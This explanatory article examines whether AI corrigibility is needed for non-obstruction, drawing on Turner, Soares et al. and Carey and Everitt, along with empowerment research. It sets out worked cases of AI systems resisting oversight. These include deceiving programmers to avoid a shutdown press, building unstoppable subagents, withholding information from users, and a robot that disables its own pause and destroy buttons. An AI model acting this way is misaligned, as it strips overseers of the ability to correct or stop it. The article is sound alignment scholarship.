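# Must an AI be corrigible in order not to obstruct its overseers?

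## What corrigibility and non-obstruction mean

Many AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to be corrigible. An AI is corrigible if the people who oversee it can correct it or shut it down, and if it does not manipulate them. In 2020, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner defined a related property called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if, for every goal in a stated set, switching it on leaves its overseer at least as well placed to reach that goal as they would have been without it.

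Turner proposed that non-obstruction is the reason to want corrigibility. If so, it matters whether an AI could be non-obstructive without being corrigible, because corrigibility has proved hard to build. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the term, offered no design that met all of its own conditions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examined three earlier proposals and found that each secured human control only under strong assumptions. Unless there is another way to get non-obstruction, every attempt to build a non-obstructive AI has to solve the problem of corrigibility first.

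### Four criteria, and a shorter definition

Soares and colleagues started from a reason to expect resistance. Suppose an AI chooses whatever actions do best by a utility function U, a rule that scores outcomes. If its programmers replace U with another function, its later actions will serve the new function, and the results will usually score worse by U. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent the replacement, even if it understands perfectly well that its programmers meant to give it the other function all along. Shutdown threatens U in the same way. A corrigible AI, they proposed, is one that does at least the following:

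1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even while it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, and any new agents it creates are corrigible too.

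Under Turner's definition, a corrigible AI lets the overseer change its policy (the rule by which it acts) and does not manipulate the overseer. He thought each condition was nearly useless without the other. An AI that accepts every correction offers little protection if it also steers the overseer towards the corrections it favours, and a scrupulously honest AI might still refuse to stop. The definition has no separate requirements for repair and successors, although an AI that has handed its work to an uncorrectable successor has arguably stopped letting anyone correct it.

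An AI can be corrigible without doing any good. Turner gives the example of an AI that hurts one random person each day and otherwise does nothing. It is corrigible because it never prevents anyone from switching it off or modifying it.

### Behaviour, incentive and intention

Turner defines corrigibility by what an AI does when someone tries to correct it. Other writers define it by the AI's incentives or intentions, and the definitions disagree about particular cases. For example, an AI that would gain by resisting shutdown, but cannot because its operators have restrained it, may count as corrigible if judged by behaviour alone. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build such a system, because a cleverer AI might find a way round the restraints. They objected similarly to penalising deception, because the AI would still have a reason to look for ways of shaping its programmers' beliefs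 that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

For the special case of a shutdown button, they therefore stated their formal conditions in terms of incentives. The AI's utility function must reward shutting down when someone presses the button. It must not reward preventing or causing a press, and it must reward building successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise the AI should pursue its ordinary task. *Simplifying Corrigibility*, a later commentary, treats these conditions as minimum requirements for a solution and notes that they were not offered as a definition.

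A calculation shows why the two conditions about pressing the button conflict. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning is that of the first two theorems in the 2015 paper. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for doing its task undisturbed and c for shutting down after a press. On its ordinary plan, the chance of a press is one half, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, or 5 + 0.5c. Deceiving the programmers lowers the task reward to 9 but cuts the chance of a press to a tenth, so the expected reward becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c. Deception has the higher expected reward whenever c is below 7.75.

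Raising c too far creates the opposite problem, because the AI then gains by causing a press. If it can give up 1 to alarm the programmers and raise the chance of a press to nine tenths, it expects 0.9 + 0.9c, which beats the ordinary plan once c exceeds 10.25. At c = 10, the same value as undisturbed work, neither trick beats the ordinary plan. This is the idea behind "utility indifference", a family of designs that try to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button.

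However, an AI with no incentive to resist shutdown can still be impossible to shut down in practice. Carey and Everitt point out that an AI that is indifferent about its shutdown button may have no reason to maintain machinery it needs only for shutting down, and may build subagents that nobody can stop.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) takes the incentive approach furthest and calls a goal corrigible if it gives the AI no reason to avoid proper updates or shutdown. The formal test compares the actual world with an imagined one where update signals sent through the proper channel don't change the AI's goal in some chosen set of situations. A goal passes if exactly the same actions are best in both worlds for every such set, because the AI then gains nothing by dodging updates. Manipulation counts against a goal only if the prospect of an update makes the manipulation worthwhile.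 An AI that manipulates people for some unrelated purpose could therefore pass, though it would not be corrigible on Turner's definition.

The third kind of definition concerns what the AI is trying to do. The second criterion of 2015 is an example, because it forbids the AI to *attempt* manipulation. Carey and Everitt observe that stating it mathematically would require a formal account of intent, and they chose a behavioural variant, which they call shutdown instructability. It requires that the AI shut down whenever the overseer requests it, that the overseer make the request whenever it is needed, and that shutting down leave the overseer no worse off than a neutral level. One can test these conditions without access to the AI's internals and without assuming that it maximises anything. They also depend on both the AI and its overseer, so an AI that passes with an attentive overseer might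 fail with a distracted one.

Shutdown instructability restricts manipulation less than corrigibility in Turner's sense does. In Carey and Everitt's example, an AI cures cancer while manipulating its overseer into giving it more computing power. The AI can still be shutdown instructable, as long as letting it continue is better on balance than stopping it. A proof about shutdown instructability therefore doesn't automatically apply to Turner's corrigibility.

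Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word far more broadly. Christiano wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and correct his mistakes, keep him informed, help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and let him acquire resources and stay in effective control of them. They should also help ensure that his AI systems keep doing all this. He expects an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences to behave this way without any special mechanism, because the overseer prefers it to. Turner thought that Christiano was applying the word to a different idea, the AI's honest effort to work out what people want and bring it about. It is much easier to argue that a non-obstructive AI must be corrigible if "corrigible" means roughly "leaves people in effective control" than if it has Turner's narrower sense, which makes the claim a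 substantial one.

### Goals and attainable utility

Turner sets non-obstruction in a two-player game, where the overseer and the AI take turns moving down a tree of choices until they reach an outcome. A goal is represented by a payoff function P, which assigns each outcome a number for how much an overseer with that goal would value it. The overseer's policy function, pol(P), describes how they would act if P were their goal. If the goal is to paint the walls blue, pol(P) is the best plan the overseer can come up with for getting blue walls, which may be a poor one. The function therefore reflects the overseer's ability as well as what they want.

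The AI has a policy too, but only one, and it cannot depend directly on P because the AI has no direct access to the overseer's goal. Fix that policy, and let the overseer follow pol(P) from some point in the game. The payoff they can then expect is their attainable utility for P at that point. Write V(P, on) for the attainable utility once the overseer has switched the AI on, and V(P, off) for the attainable utility if they leave it off. Turner's Definition 1 is then that an AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

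V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every P in S.

The condition applies to each goal in S separately, so a huge gain for one goal cannot make up for a loss for another. Turner would tolerate a very small loss, and he would measure attainable utility over a reasonable period, such as a year. He added that, strictly, the condition should hold at every later point of the game with the AI on. He excluded goals that no AI could satisfy, such as the goal that nobody ever activate one.

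The definition depends on what would actually happen, whatever the AI was trying to do. If switching on a friendly AI set off a nuclear bomb through an unlikely chain of events, the AI would count as obstructive. Turner conceded that real people do not have payoff functions, but defended assuming that they do as a way to understand the simplest case first.

### A game with three outcomes

Turner illustrated the definition with a small game. The overseer first decides whether to switch the AI on. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. This means only the AI can deliver pancakes.

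Turner gave no payoffs, so suppose an overseer values their first choice at 10, their second at 4 and their last at 2. There are six possible rankings of the three outcomes. With the AI off, a competent overseer chooses donuts or dogs, whichever they prefer.

| Overseer's ranking | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes, donuts, dogs | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 (obstructed) |
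| Pancakes, dogs, donuts | 4 | 10 | 2 (obstructed) | 4 |
| Donuts, pancakes, dogs | 10 | 4 (obstructed) | 10 | 2 (obstructed) |
| Donuts, dogs, pancakes | 10 | 2 (obstructed) | 10 | 4 (obstructed) |
| Dogs, pancakes, donuts | 10 | 4 (obstructed) | 2 (obstructed) | 10 |
| Dogs, donuts, pancakes | 10 | 2 (obstructed) | 4 (obstructed) | 10 |

An AI that picks pancakes obstructs every goal that puts something else first. One that picks donuts obstructs the goals that rank dogs above donuts, and one that picks dogs obstructs the goals that rank donuts above dogs. If S contains all six rankings, every policy open to the AI obstructs at least one of them. Once the AI is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the overseer wants, and the AI's fixed choice suits them only by chance.

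Whether an AI obstructs its overseer also depends on the overseer's competence. If the overseer would take the donuts every time, whatever they prefer, an AI that picks donuts now obstructs none of the six goals, because the overseer would have done the same.

Now suppose the AI can also let the overseer choose among the three outcomes. If it does, a competent overseer gets 10 under every ranking, and the AI obstructs none of the goals. This was Turner's answer to how one fixed policy could serve many different goals. The overseer's policy changes with the goal even though the AI's does not, so an AI can preserve value across many goals by leaving the overseer some control over the result.

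### What "necessary" means here

Corrigibility is necessary for non-obstruction if every policy that is non-obstructive for S is also corrigible. A single counterexample would refute this claim, however many AIs have both properties. In the original pancake game, the overseer has no move after switching the AI on, so nobody can correct the AI. But if S contains only the two rankings that put pancakes first, the AI that picks pancakes is still non-obstructive, so the claim is false for a set this narrow. The versions worth arguing about concern broad sets of goals, or restrict the kinds of AI and overseer in some other way.

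Corrigibility is sufficient for non-obstruction if every corrigible policy is non-obstructive. Turner thought this was generally true, except for an AI that acts too fast for anyone to correct in time. Evidence that corrigibility is sufficient is not evidence that it is necessary, because even if correction reliably protects an overseer's goals, something else might protect them too.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so neither guarantees the other. This doesn't settle Turner's question, which is about non-obstruction rather than net benefit. Carey and Everitt, for instance, call a policy beneficial if the overseer's expected utility is at least neutral, which depends only on the goal the overseer actually has. Non-obstruction covers goals the overseer might have had instead. An AI could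 easily benefit people with one goal while obstructing people with most other goals, as the pancake game shows.

There is also a practical claim that designers would be unwise to do without corrigibility. Turner accepted this one. It is hard to know beforehand that an AI will be non-obstructive for a wide range of goals, and he wanted people to be able to correct it if they had judged wrongly. The advice would hold even if someone described an AI that was non-obstructive and impossible to correct, since designers would still need grounds for believing that they had built that AI and not a dangerous one that resembled it.

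### How the question developed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the paper's four authors worked, announced the report by Soares and colleagues in *New paper* on 18 October 2014. The report went to a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. Turner published his argument in 2020, and Michael Dennis replied in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. In 2021 Joe Collman published a critique of Turner's criterion. He objected that an overseer may already do extremely well on some goals without the AI, so it is a poor idea to insist that the AI not worsen the overseer's results on any of them. Carey and Everitt presented their theorem, which partly confirms Dennis's conjecture, at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence in the summer of 2023. The independence result for net benefit followed in July 2025, and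 Hudson's definition by incentive in October 2025.

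## The view that corrigibility is one route among several

Turner argued that nobody can state in full what they want. Even if engineers could build an AI that perfectly pursued whatever goal they wrote down, they couldn't write down the right one, and an AI that perfectly pursued the wrong goal might do enormous damage. Turner concluded that designers should aim for an AI that would turn out well for many of the goals people might have. It should at least not obstruct any of those goals, even if it can't help with all of them.

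As the pancake game showed, an AI with one fixed policy can suit many goals if it leaves the overseer some control, because the overseer's actions depend on their goal. Someone who wants a forest plants trees, and someone who wants farmland clears them. Turner thought people were far more likely to pursue their own goals well than to build an AI that does so for them, because only they know what they want.

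Manipulation is harmful because it weakens the connection between what people want and what they do. Turner imagined asking an AI to help him choose a pair of shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes whatever he had wanted beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated him, and it has obstructed most of the preferences he might have had. A non-obstructive AI therefore cannot harmfully manipulate its overseer, even though manipulation is not part of the definition.

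Being able to correct the AI helps an overseer keep control of the future, but the argument requires only that the overseer keep that control, by whatever means. Turner saw non-obstruction as a hedge against not knowing one's own goal. If something other than corrigibility provided the same hedge, he saw no reason to care whether anyone could literally correct the AI, at least in the simplified setting where overseers have payoff functions.

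### The graph of attainable utility over goals

Turner pictured this as a graph, with goals along the horizontal axis and the overseer's attainable utility for each goal on the vertical axis. One line shows this utility with the AI off, and another shows it with the AI on. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if the "on" line never drops below the "off" line in that set.

Each point on the lines represents a separate imagined case, in which the overseer has a particular goal and does their best to achieve it. An overseer with one field could therefore score well both on growing wheat there and on building houses there, although they could never do both. Turner drew the "off" line as nearly flat, with a slight rise at human values, because he thought people could make reasonable progress on most goals if they tried.

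The table gives illustrative scores out of 100 for four goals that Turner marked on his graphs. The paperclip maximiser is a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible.

| Overseer's goal | No AI | Paperclip maximiser | Empowering AI that nobody can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | 20 | 97 | 60 |
| Human values | 25 | 1 | 70 |
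| Painting things blue | 20 | 1 | 60 |
| Torture | 20 | 1 | 60 |

The paperclip maximiser produces a spike, in that it would help an overseer who wanted paperclips but leave overseers with other goals unable to achieve much. Almost any goal takes materials, energy and some freedom to act, and the maximiser makes more paperclips if it takes all of these for itself. Turner suspected that most AIs that perfectly maximise a reward would have this effect, so their designers would have to give them exactly the right goal.

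The size of the damage also depends on the overseer's ability. Turner noted that if people were much cleverer than the paperclip maximiser, they could switch it on and barely notice a difference.

Turner defines a person's power as their average ability to achieve goals, given some weighting of the goals. If the four goals in the table have equal weight, the paperclip maximiser raises the overseer's power from 21.25 to 25, despite ruining three of the four. This happens only because paperclips make up a quarter of the list. Among thousands of goals, one high value would hardly affect the average. Non-obstruction is a stricter requirement than maintaining power, because an AI that is non-obstructive for a set of goals can't lower the overseer's power for any weighting of those goals.

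The last row shows why the choice of goals in the set matters. An AI that empowers everyone also empowers torturers. Turner considered an AI that helped with most goals but blocked torture. Such an AI would be non-obstructive for any set of goals that excludes torture. He thought it would reduce misuse but would probably be hard to build, and he was more worried about accidents than misuse.

### Turner's counterexamples

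Turner's simplest counterexample is an AI that goes into hiding. It returns the small amount of energy it has used, stays out of everyone's way, and destroys itself when people build a friendly AI. Whatever the overseer's goal, they do just as well as if they had never switched it on. Nobody can correct the AI because nobody can find it. If such an AI is possible, non-obstruction doesn't require corrigibility. But nobody would have a reason to build it, so someone who believes that every *useful* non-obstructive AI must be corrigible could accept the example without giving up that belief.

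The empowering AI in the last column of the table is more interesting, because people would want it. Without trying to work out what they want, it makes them much better at achieving things in general and then lets them determine their own future, but they can't modify it or switch it off. Every score in its column is higher than the score without an AI. Turner accepted that this AI was literally incorrigible, though he thought the word had the wrong connotations for something so helpful.

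However, Turner specified this AI only by its effect on the graph, not by what it does from day to day or how it responds when someone tries to switch it off. If it defeats every attempt to switch it off, it must be able to frustrate at least some of the overseer's plans, and it isn't obvious that it could do that without lowering the scores for some goals. The example shows that the two definitions differ, but not that any policy could fit the description.

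In a third case, from Turner's later exchange with Collman, an AI gives the overseer a lot of money and shuts off. Turner used it to show that an AI can help with a goal and its exact opposite, since money is equally useful to someone who wants as many trees as possible in a valley and someone who wants as few as possible. The case counts against the necessity of corrigibility only if nobody can stop the AI before it has handed over the money. After that it does nothing, so there is nothing left to correct.

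Collman pointed out that the gift helps only if the overseer spends it competently. He imagined an overseer whose software had a hidden error that removed minus signs, so that an attempt to minimise something would maximise it. Giving that overseer more money would make things worse. Turner agreed that this could happen and said he had never claimed the gift would work for every overseer.

### An AI that serves whichever goal it is told

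Turner also described a policy that would do as well as possible for the vast majority of goals. It adds a channel of communication to the game:

1. On each turn, the overseer takes an action and also tells the AI which goal they want it to pursue.
2. The state of the game records what the overseer just did, including the message, so the AI's policy can respond to it.
3. The AI takes the best action for the goal in the message, allowing for how an overseer with that goal will act.

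The AI still has one fixed policy, but the policy now takes the overseer's goal as an input. If the pancake game had such an input, each overseer would get whichever they asked for, dogs or pancakes. This is much better than non-obstruction, because the AI gives each overseer the best result it can. Turner expected that, in practice, an AI that could serve more goals would serve them less well.

This AI is a doubtful counterexample, and Turner didn't list it as one. If the overseer dislikes what it is doing, they can name another goal and it will change course immediately, which is a large part of what people want from a corrigible AI. But naming a new goal changes only what the AI does next, and the construction includes no way to rewrite the rule that connects messages to actions.

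The AI also has no special provision for a request to stop. Suppose an overseer asks for blue walls, then reaches for the off switch because the paint smells poisonous. The AI is choosing the best action for getting blue walls, so it has a reason to keep painting. The overseer would have to realise that they need to send a new goal, such as blue walls with nobody poisoned, and the AI would have to keep accepting new goals.

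A clearer counterexample comes from changing the AI slightly so that it obeys the first message and ignores every later one. Nobody can correct this AI, but an overseer who describes their goal accurately and never changes it does just as well as before. The AI is therefore non-obstructive for goals that stay fixed, though it would work badly for anyone who misspoke or changed their mind.

The original construction doesn't clearly avoid this problem. While the AI pursues one goal, a later message naming another goal threatens it, just as replacing the utility function threatens the AI that Soares and colleagues described. Turner's AI lacks a reason to block the channel only because it assumes the overseer will keep acting on the goal they just named. Whether it stays open to correction therefore depends on what its designers assume about the overseer changing their mind.

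### Why Turner recommends corrigibility anyway

Despite his counterexamples, Turner thought people should probably try to build corrigible AI, for the practical reason already mentioned. His theoretical argument takes the graph as given, but designers have to decide whether to switch on an AI without seeing the graph.

A calculation shows how much the ability to correct a mistake could matter. Suppose there is a probability p that the designers have built the empowering AI, which is worth 70 for human values. Otherwise, they have built something that will permanently ruin the world, which they score at −1,000. Leaving the AI off is worth 25. If nobody can correct the AI, switching it on has the higher expected value only if 70p − 1,000(1 − p) is greater than 25, which requires p to be above about 96%.

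Suppose the overseer would catch a bad AI four times out of five and get back to 25. The bad case is then worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −180, so p only has to be above 82%. If correction always worked, any chance of having built the good AI would be enough. These numbers are invented, but the required confidence falls whenever correction can prevent some of the loss.

An important gap in the argument is that designers also need evidence that the AI is corrigible, since a dangerous AI might accept corrections during testing and refuse them later. Turner's advice makes sense if it is easier to establish that an AI is corrigible than that it is non-obstructive for a wide range of goals. This seems somewhat plausible, because corrigibility concerns how the AI behaves towards the overseer and their attempts to correct it, whereas non-obstruction concerns everything the AI does that affects any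 of the goals. But a corrigible AI must also not manipulate anyone, and Turner was unsure that "manipulation" was a clear enough concept to define directly.

He left open whether someone could prove that an AI is very likely to be non-obstructive, given cautious assumptions about how capable the overseer is. Such a proof would remove much of the practical reason to insist on corrigibility.

### Empowerment as an objective

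In 2020, Turner knew of only one attempt to build an empowering AI directly, a method called Assistance via Empowerment. Researchers have since developed the approach considerably. They usually start from a measure also called empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. A person who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, since 2³ = 8, while a person whose actions all lead to the same outcome has none. An AI can maximise this measure without knowing what the person wants.

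That makes it attractive as a training signal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to assistants built on language models. The assistant learns to complete the obvious, general parts of a task without people having to supply preference data.

The closest match to Turner's empowering AI comes from two papers by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the AI has a model of how a person would act for each goal they might have, which plays the same role as Turner's pol(P). It forms no beliefs about which goal the person actually has. For each possible goal g, it estimates the person's chance of attaining it, C(g), with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

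I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, preferably 2. Further formulas combine the power of different people at different times, and the AI tends to choose actions that lead to a higher total.

An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), tested a version of this objective in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is the behaviour Turner hoped for, but the simulated world was very simple, and nobody in it tried to stop or correct the robot.

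However, an AI that maximises power in this sense could still obstruct some goals. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of attaining one goal and a 40% chance of attaining another. With ζ = 2, these contribute 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 to the sum. If the AI shifts the chances to 90% and 10%, they contribute 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The person's measured power has gone up, but if they have the second goal, their chance of attaining it has fallen from 40% to 10%.

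Heitzig and Potham chose this property deliberately. They consider someone who can choose between two certain outcomes more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. This is a reasonable account of power, but it means the AI will accept a loss on one goal for a large enough gain on another, which non-obstruction forbids. They also suggest using long-term power as a limit on what the AI may do while pursuing something else. The limit would apply to the total, so it wouldn't protect each goal either.

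Empowering one person can also disempower others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant that maximised one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals in the same grid. The paper tested four kinds of assistant, each in 100 random layouts. Compared with an assistant that moved at random, the empowering assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do. Sometimes it stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout, it left the bystander trapped behind a box because freeing them would not have increased the user's empowerment.

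Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward as a result. Turner's definition, like the original assistant's objective, leaves out bystanders, so an AI could be non-obstructive for its overseer while making life worse for everyone else.

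Heitzig and Potham deal with this by giving extra weight to people with little power. At one natural setting of their formula, if the AI takes away a person's last choice between two options, no gain for one other equally powerful person can make up for it.

Their result on shutdown is the most relevant to Turner's argument. They analysed a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button on itself. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power, because it gives them another choice. But the person loses the robot's help while it is paused, and loses it for good if they destroy it. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if it is helpful enough, or if it expects the person to use the buttons too often.

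In the paper's numerical example, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100. The robot disables the destroy button if there is more than a negligible chance that the person would press it. It keeps the pause button only if it puts the chance of a press below about one in eleven, because the button adds one bit to the person's power, while a pause removes about ten.

This robot is an empowering AI that resists correction, and its behavior is derived from an explicit objective, not just stipulated. Heitzig and Potham call it corrigible, but they mainly mean that it asks for confirmation before acting on an order. For example, if the person makes a mistake one time in ten and is fairly patient, the robot asks once and then obeys. It isn't corrigible in Turner's sense. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if the truth would make them worse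 at achieving their goals. Because the robot does these things only when they increase total human power, Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether they are undesirable. Turner's theory supports a similar conclusion, since it treats correction as valuable only for what it does for people's goals.

His practical argument supports the opposite conclusion. The robot disables the pause button when its model implies that it is very helpful and that people will often pause it. A robot with a mistaken model could easily overestimate its help, and people who had noticed the mistake would want to pause it more often, so the robot would disable the button just when they needed it. Heitzig and Potham warn more generally that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

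Potham also co-wrote a proposal that puts correction first. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI that regards itself as a flawed tool and concentrates on empowering the person it works for to fix its flaws. In both proposals the AI empowers people, but the importance of power over the AI itself is very different. For Potham and Harms it is the whole purpose, while in the example with the buttons, the ability to pause the robot adds one bit to the hundred that the person already has.

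## The view that corrigibility is the only route

If Turner's counterexamples are sound, an AI can leave its overseer free to pursue every one of their goals while giving them no way to correct it. Michael Dennis suggested that this might be impossible. The only records of his suggestion are two short accounts by other people, and they differ. Turner credits Dennis with the open question of whether anyone can prove that some kind of corrigibility, or another desirable property, follows from non-obstruction across many possible environments. Carey and Everitt credit him with the stronger suggestion that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

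The difference matters because their theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies only the overseer's goal and behaviour. One could apply it separately to other environments, but each application requires the AI to be non-obstructive for an enormous range of goals. Turner's wording leaves room for another kind of result, where the variety comes from the environments. For example, a gardening robot might be required not to obstruct a few ordinary goals in each of a thousand unfamiliar gardens. It might be unable to do this without letting the owners correct it, even if none of them had unusual goals. The theorem neither proves nor refutes this.

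### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt reduce correction to a single request to shut down. They expect this case to be the most important part of the general one, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. One can also treat a longer interaction as a series of such requests, where the AI's decision at each moment is its response to the overseer and everything it did earlier is preparation.

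Their running example is a highly capable future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Some users benefit from the conversation and others would be better off without it. The user is the overseer, and events happen in this order:

1. The AI makes a first decision, D₁. The chatbot chooses how to conduct the conversation, including whether to manipulate the user.
2. The overseer makes a request, H. If H = 0, they have asked the AI to shut down. If H = 1, they let it carry on.
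3. The AI makes a second decision, D₂. The chatbot might close, or it might open a new chat window and keep talking.
4. The AI and any subagents it has created either shut down (S = 0) or keep running (S = 1).
5. The overseer gets a utility, U, a number for how well things turned out for them.

In the model, these are causes and effects. Every variable except the AI's two decisions, D₁ and D₂, has a rule that fixes its value from earlier variables and chance events. The AI's policy supplies the rules for D₁ and D₂. Because the rules are separate, one can replace any of them without changing the others. For example, do(H = 0) means replacing the overseer's usual rule with one that makes them request shutdown, whatever they would otherwise have done.

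The model separates D₂ from S because an AI may decide to stop but fail to do so. For example, if its first decision was to create copies of itself that take no orders, it can close its own window while the copies keep running. An AI may also be stopped without deciding to, if the overseer shuts it down regardless of its second decision. Unlike the earlier off-switch game, this model lets the overseer follow any rule, sensible or not.

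One possible policy for the chatbot, "respect-obey", is to do what the user asks without manipulating them. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of all users and −1 to the other half, and shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. Users who aren't manipulated ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they would lose by continuing. Their expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the value Carey and Everitt give for this policy.

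### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An AI is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

An obedient AI would certainly shut down if something made the overseer request it. A chatbot that ignores all shutdown requests is disobedient even if its devoted user never makes one, because it would keep running if they did. Carey and Everitt use "obedience on distribution" for the weaker property of never ignoring a request that the overseer really makes.

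Obedience depends on whether the AI does what it is asked, not on its willingness. A chatbot that always tries to shut down when asked, but keeps running one time in a hundred because of a fault, is not obedient.

The second condition concerns the overseer. Let x be everything they observe before deciding whether to ask, and let U₀ be the utility they would get if the AI shut down at that point. The overseer is vigilant if

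E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0,

where E stands for expected value. In words, if what they observe implies that they would do better under shutdown, they request it. They may also request it when there is no need. A user who always closes the chatbot immediately is vigilant without knowing anything about it, but needs more information to keep the good conversations and stop only the bad ones.

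A vigilant overseer can still make mistakes. Suppose an overseer's evidence implies a 70% chance that they will gain 1 by continuing and a 30% chance that they will lose 1. The expected gain is 0.4, so they can continue and still be vigilant, although they will regret it three times in ten. Sincerely believing that everything is fine doesn't make an overseer vigilant, because the expected values depend on the AI's real policy, including what it will do later. If that policy and the overseer's evidence together imply an expected loss, a vigilant overseer asks the AI to stop.

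Carey and Everitt require the AI to ensure that its overseer is vigilant with probability 1, which perfect obedience doesn't guarantee. In one of their examples, an AI built on utility indifference would shut down if asked. The design removes its incentive to influence the shutdown request, but the AI still gets a small reward for manipulating its overseer, so it manipulates them. As a result, the overseer sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they would prefer.

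The last condition, caution, requires that shutting the AI down leave the overseer, on average, no worse off than the neutral level of 0 (E[U₀] ≥ 0). An AI is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. The respect-obey chatbot meets all three conditions.

### How close this comes to corrigibility

An obedient AI does much of what Soares and colleagues wanted in 2015. It meets the shutdown part of their first criterion, though it could still resist other alterations. It also has to repair safety measures such as the wire from the shutdown button, because if the wire stayed broken, a request would no longer lead to shutdown. The definition of S also covers subagents, so an AI that has created unstoppable successors cannot achieve S = 0 and therefore cannot be obedient.

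The criterion against manipulation and deception fits less well. Carey and Everitt argue that a cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or secrecy to avoid shutdown. They accept that other kinds of manipulation remain possible, as with the AI that cures cancer. If its other actions made up for the harm, an AI might change the overseer's mood or preferences, or even manipulate them into being vigilant, perhaps by frightening them.

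The paper's claim about secrecy seems too strong. In a case that is not in the paper, half of a chatbot's conversations would be worth 3 to the user and half would be worth −1, and the chatbot knows which are which. If it tells users, they stop the bad conversations and get 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average. If it tells them nothing, every conversation has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Since this is better than the 0 they would get from shutdown, users can carry on every time and still be vigilant.

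The secretive chatbot closes when asked, and shutting it down does no harm, so it is shutdown instructable. But it avoids shutdown in half of its conversations by withholding information that would have made users stop it. The definition permits this because vigilance depends only on the overseer's evidence, which the AI partly controls. Ensuring vigilance does stop the AI from using secrecy to become worse than shutdown, but this protects the overseer less than honesty would.

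### Why the conditions protect the overseer

Proposition 6 in Carey and Everitt's paper is that every shutdown instructable AI is beneficial, meaning that the overseer's expected utility is at least 0. A slightly shortened version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any observation x that has some chance of occurring, and suppose that E[U | x] is less than E[U₀ | x].
2. A vigilant overseer always requests shutdown after observing x.
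3. An obedient AI then shuts down.
4. What happens after x is therefore the same as under shutdown, so E[U | x] and E[U₀ | x] are equal. This contradicts the supposition in the first step.

It follows that E[U | x] is at least E[U₀ | x] for every observation that can occur. Averaging over the observations gives

E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

Caution adds that E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0 as well.

The proof uses caution only in its last line. Obedience and vigilance are enough to show that the overseer does at least as well as under shutdown. The proof also relies only on requests the overseer actually makes, so obedience on distribution would be enough to protect this particular overseer. Full obedience matters when the overseer might have had other goals.

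### Non-obstruction and changes of goal

In Carey and Everitt's terms, an AI weakly outperforms shutdown if E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. Their printed definition has a strict inequality, but the theorem holds only if ties count, because an AI that always shuts down is perfectly obedient and does exactly as well as shutdown.

Non-obstruction is defined relative to a list of goals the overseer might have. Each goal in turn replaces the rule for U, and the way the overseer would make requests if they had that goal replaces the rule for H. An AI is non-obstructive for the list if, for every goal, it weakly outperforms shutdown after both replacements.

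Suppose a user who disliked the chatbot comes to enjoy it. This changes the rule for U. If they also stop asking it to close, the rule for H changes too. The AI's policy stays the same, so the AI can respond to the change only through what the user does.

The two new rules serve the same role as Turner's P and pol(P), although pol(P) covers everything the overseer does and the new rule for H covers only their request. Turner's baseline is an AI that nobody ever switched on, whereas the baseline here is shutdown at the moment of the request.

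Some changes would be an unfair test of the AI. Suppose a user gains 1 unit of value from every conversation with a chatbot, so they never ask it to stop. Later they stop enjoying the conversations and lose 1 unit from each, but out of habit they still don't ask it to stop. They would be better off if the chatbot shut down, yet even a perfectly obedient chatbot would keep talking to them.

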